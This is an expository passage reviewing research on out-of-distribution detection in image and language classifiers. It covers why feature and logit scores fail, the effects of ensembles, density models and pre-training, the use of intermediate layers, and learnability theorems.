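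Both AUROCs fall to 50% when the means coincide, so the gap doesn't simply grow as classes get closer. Balachandran had earlier reported a strong link between closeness and the size of the gap, with a correlation of −0.79, but retracted it because the measure of closeness was itself a detection score, which made the argument circular. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035.

### Uncertain about the label or about novelty

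Scores computed from logits also have the first fault, because two images with the same feature vector have the same logits. They have a second fault, because a network can give similar logits to several known classes even when the image clearly belongs to one of them.

A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse has at least three correct ImageNet labels, so a classifier may split its probability between them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images with several valid labels, and tested how well logit scores separate these from ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was only about 60%. The test used the hardest known images, so it overstates the problem for ImageNet as a whole. But these images come from the same source as the rest of the known data, so a detector shouldn't flag them.

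The opposite error, a confident one, occurs when a novel image resembles one known class and no other. Li and colleagues ran 14 networks on the same three novel datasets. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for maximum softmax probability and above 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy. Using maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-OOD, a ResNet-18 accepted 83.2% of the novel images and the largest DINOv2 network accepted 56.2%. These figures measure how often confident errors occur, but not how many come from overlapping features.

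In the paper, all the logit scores were near chance on Textures images labelled "striped". This example is weaker than it looks because such images often show zebras, a known ImageNet class, as Bitterwolf and colleagues found. Some of the classifier's confidence is therefore justified.

The second example is a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the 95% threshold, it accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so only the style and source of the text are new. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, the model accepted 83% to 88% according to the paper's table, but more than 92% according to its main text.

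### Combined scores, ensembles and generative models

Adding feature scores to logit scores would help if the two failed on different images. Li and colleagues tried this by putting Mahalanobis distance and maximum softmax probability on a common scale and summing them. The sum did better than either score alone for some networks on Textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

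An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained on the same data. The networks may disagree about an input unlike any they have seen, and this disagreement reflects uncertainty about the right parameters. Li and colleagues object that the disagreement should disappear as the training set grows, even though novel classes will still exist. They illustrate this with a Bayesian last layer trained on airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network.

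The objection is weaker for a score based on disagreement alone. AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so halving the disagreement on every input would leave it unchanged. The experiment used the maximum probability of the averaged prediction, which also reflects uncertainty about the label. As disagreement shrinks, that score comes to depend mostly on label uncertainty.

A generative model estimates the density p(x) of the known data, and Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that a better estimate can make a worse detector. Known and novel inputs follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model whose mean is far below 0 fits the known data poorly, but it ranks smaller inputs as more familiar, which gives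 an AUROC of 92.1%.

That advantage depends on knowing where the novel inputs are. If their mean were −2 instead, the badly fitted model would have an AUROC of 7.9%, while the correct one would still have 85.5%. The example shows that density is not the ideal score for a particular novel class, but it doesn't provide a better score for someone who knows nothing about q.

The effect also appears in real features. Li and colleagues took the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced its covariance with one that treats all directions alike. The model fitted known ImageNet features less and less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. They also tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to remove noise from images. It detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on Textures, where it could often restore noisy pictures accurately without having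 trained on them.

### How much pre-training helps

The most successful response to this argument has been to use a network with richer features. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) pre-trained networks on a much larger image collection, usually ImageNet-21K, and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the novel data, their best AUROC was 96%, up from an earlier record of about 85%. They also scored about 96% when they did the task themselves, although they had the easier job of recognising CIFAR-10's ten classes.

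The table gives some of their results in percent. BiT is a family of pre-trained ResNets.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, small | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| BiT, large | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| Vision transformer | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained without labels | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.3 |

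Pre-training data alone doesn't explain the gain. The large BiT network had the same kind of pre-training as the transformer and was slightly more accurate, but it scored eight points lower with softmax. Pre-training labels also matter. Of the two transformers with about 89% accuracy, the one pre-trained with labels scored four points higher with Mahalanobis distance and more than seven points higher with softmax.

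Part of the improvement may come from having seen the "novel" classes before. ImageNet-21K includes many kinds of animal and vehicle, so a network pre-trained on it has probably already learned to tell a truck from a pickup. Li and colleagues found signs of this when they compared 54 ImageNet classifiers. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the novel images in ImageNet-OOD, were much better at detecting those images than similar networks, although their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same. The improvement is useful to someone whose novel classes appear in the pre-training data, but it is weaker evidence that a network can detect classes it has never seen.

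Fort and colleagues also gave a linear classifier one labelled image of each CIFAR-10 class, along with the known CIFAR-100 images. Using the transformer's features, it reached an AUROC of 98.7%. The features therefore already contained the information needed to remove most of the error left after pre-training. As with Li and colleagues' oracle, a few examples were enough to show the classifier which differences mattered.

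Li and colleagues found that even with the largest DINOv2 network, pre-trained on 142 million images, the oracle's error on the harder ImageNet-OOD data was still above 5%. The best of six ordinary scores did worse than the oracle, and choosing directions with hindsight recovered much of the difference. Pre-training reduces both faults, but the first shrinks slowly.

### Is the oracle's error irreducible?

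A nonlinear detector can avoid some of the errors that the oracle makes, because the oracle is linear. Li and colleagues' claim that no detection method can remove the oracle's error is therefore too strong. Suppose two known classes are tightly clustered at −2 and 2 on a single feature, and a novel class is clustered at 0. A linear score can only rise or fall along the feature, so it ranks one known class above the novel one and the other below it, which gives an AUROC of 50%. The distance to the nearest known class mean is nonlinear and separates the novel class from both known classes perfectly.

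Real feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which makes such an arrangement less of an obstacle for a linear oracle. Still, the oracle's error is an upper estimate of how much the features overlap, because a nonlinear classifier with enough labelled examples might do better. Only the overlap that remains for the best possible classifier is irreducible.

Images of two classes can be distinguishable even if their last-layer features overlap completely. Each layer of an ordinary network computes its output from the previous layer's output, so it can discard information about the image but not recover it. A difference between cats and dogs that is missing from the last layer may still be present in an earlier one.

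Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked for such differences by applying the energy formula to the activations of every layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. They chose in hindsight both the best hidden layer and whether high energy in that layer meant "known" or "novel". AUROC was 90.3% on near-OOD data, up from 87.6% with ordinary energy, and 96.0% on far-OOD data, up from 91.2%.

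The best layer varied with the novel data, so in practice it can't be chosen in advance, just as the best directions can't. Guglielmo and Masana also combined the energies of all layers without using the novel data to choose among them. Their best version had AUROCs of 85.1% and 89.0%, below those of ordinary energy, because the detector had no way to select the most useful layers.

Other experiments differ on how useful the earlier layers are. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested networks without training them on the known classes and found that switching to a single earlier layer brought small and inconsistent gains at best. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) added features from several layers of a vision transformer to those of the last layer. This improved the paper's own detector on every dataset and helped nearest neighbours, but sometimes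 made relative Mahalanobis distance worse. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that earlier layers often contain information that the penultimate layer lacks, though it tested how well networks classify shifted data, not how well they detect new classes.

One of Balachandran's tests shows that an oracle's limit applies only to the features it uses. Mahalanobis distance on the full feature vector had an AUROC of 94.0%, while the supervised classifier, which used only the 77-number summary, had 91.8%.

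### What learning theory proves

All these experiments concern particular networks. Researchers in learning theory have studied whether any procedure could succeed with enough images of the known classes and none of the novel ones. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that the answer depends on which pairs of known and novel distributions are possible. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results to AUROC.

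Detection is defined as learnable over a collection of pairs if the procedure's average error approaches the lowest error possible with the rules available to it, and the same rate of convergence holds for every pair in the collection. Except in trivial cases, detection is not learnable if the collection contains every conceivable pair.

One obstacle is that known and novel classes can overlap in feature space. Suppose one region contains 20% of known inputs and 60% of novel ones, and the rest are easy to separate. If π is the novel share of all inputs, a detector that accepts the region errs on 0.6π of all inputs, and one that rejects it errs on 0.2(1 − π). Accepting is therefore better when π is below 25%, and rejecting is better when it is above. The training images are the same in either case, so no procedure that relies only on them can always make the better choice.

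A detector can fail even when known and novel inputs do not overlap. For example, known inputs might fall anywhere between 0 and 1 except at a single unknown point, where all the novel inputs fall. After any finite number of known examples, that point could still be almost anywhere. A detector that accepts inputs falling between the examples will probably accept the novel ones, and a detector that rejects them will reject nearly all new known inputs. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that for every detection procedure, there is some non-overlapping pair of known and novel distributions on which its expected error is at least π(1 − π), where π is the share of inputs that are novel. This is 25% if half of the inputs are novel. Their result strengthens an earlier one by Fang and colleagues.

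Detection becomes possible with stronger assumptions. The next table uses a weaker sense of "learnable", in which some number of images must be enough for each pair, but no single number has to be enough for all pairs.

| Assumption about known and novel inputs | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No |
| They are more than a given distance τ apart | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly, within a given limit | Yes |
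| They don't overlap, and the known region is convex (has no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and known inputs have an ordinary density | Yes |

The procedure for the second row is a version of nearest neighbours with a fixed threshold. It accepts any input within distance τ of a known training input. No novel input can be that close to a known one, so the detector never accepts a novel input. It rejects fewer known inputs as the balls of radius τ around the training inputs fill the known region.

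Smoothness, meaning a limit on how quickly the novel density can change, helps for a similar reason. If that density is zero at a known input, a small ball around the input contains very little of the novel class. This is one of the few positive results for near-OOD detection, whose feasibility Fang and colleagues describe as an open question. But someone has to know the limit, just as they have to know τ.

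If novel inputs may come twice as close to the known classes, the ball procedure needs balls half as wide. Covering the same ten-dimensional region then takes roughly 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many balls, and the number of training images has to grow with them.

These theorems apply to whatever the detector receives as input. Photographs of cats and dogs hardly overlap, so a detector that works from pixels could in principle separate them. If the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gives cats and dogs the same features, the overlapping case applies to a detector that works from those features. More photographs of cats would then help only if they changed the features.
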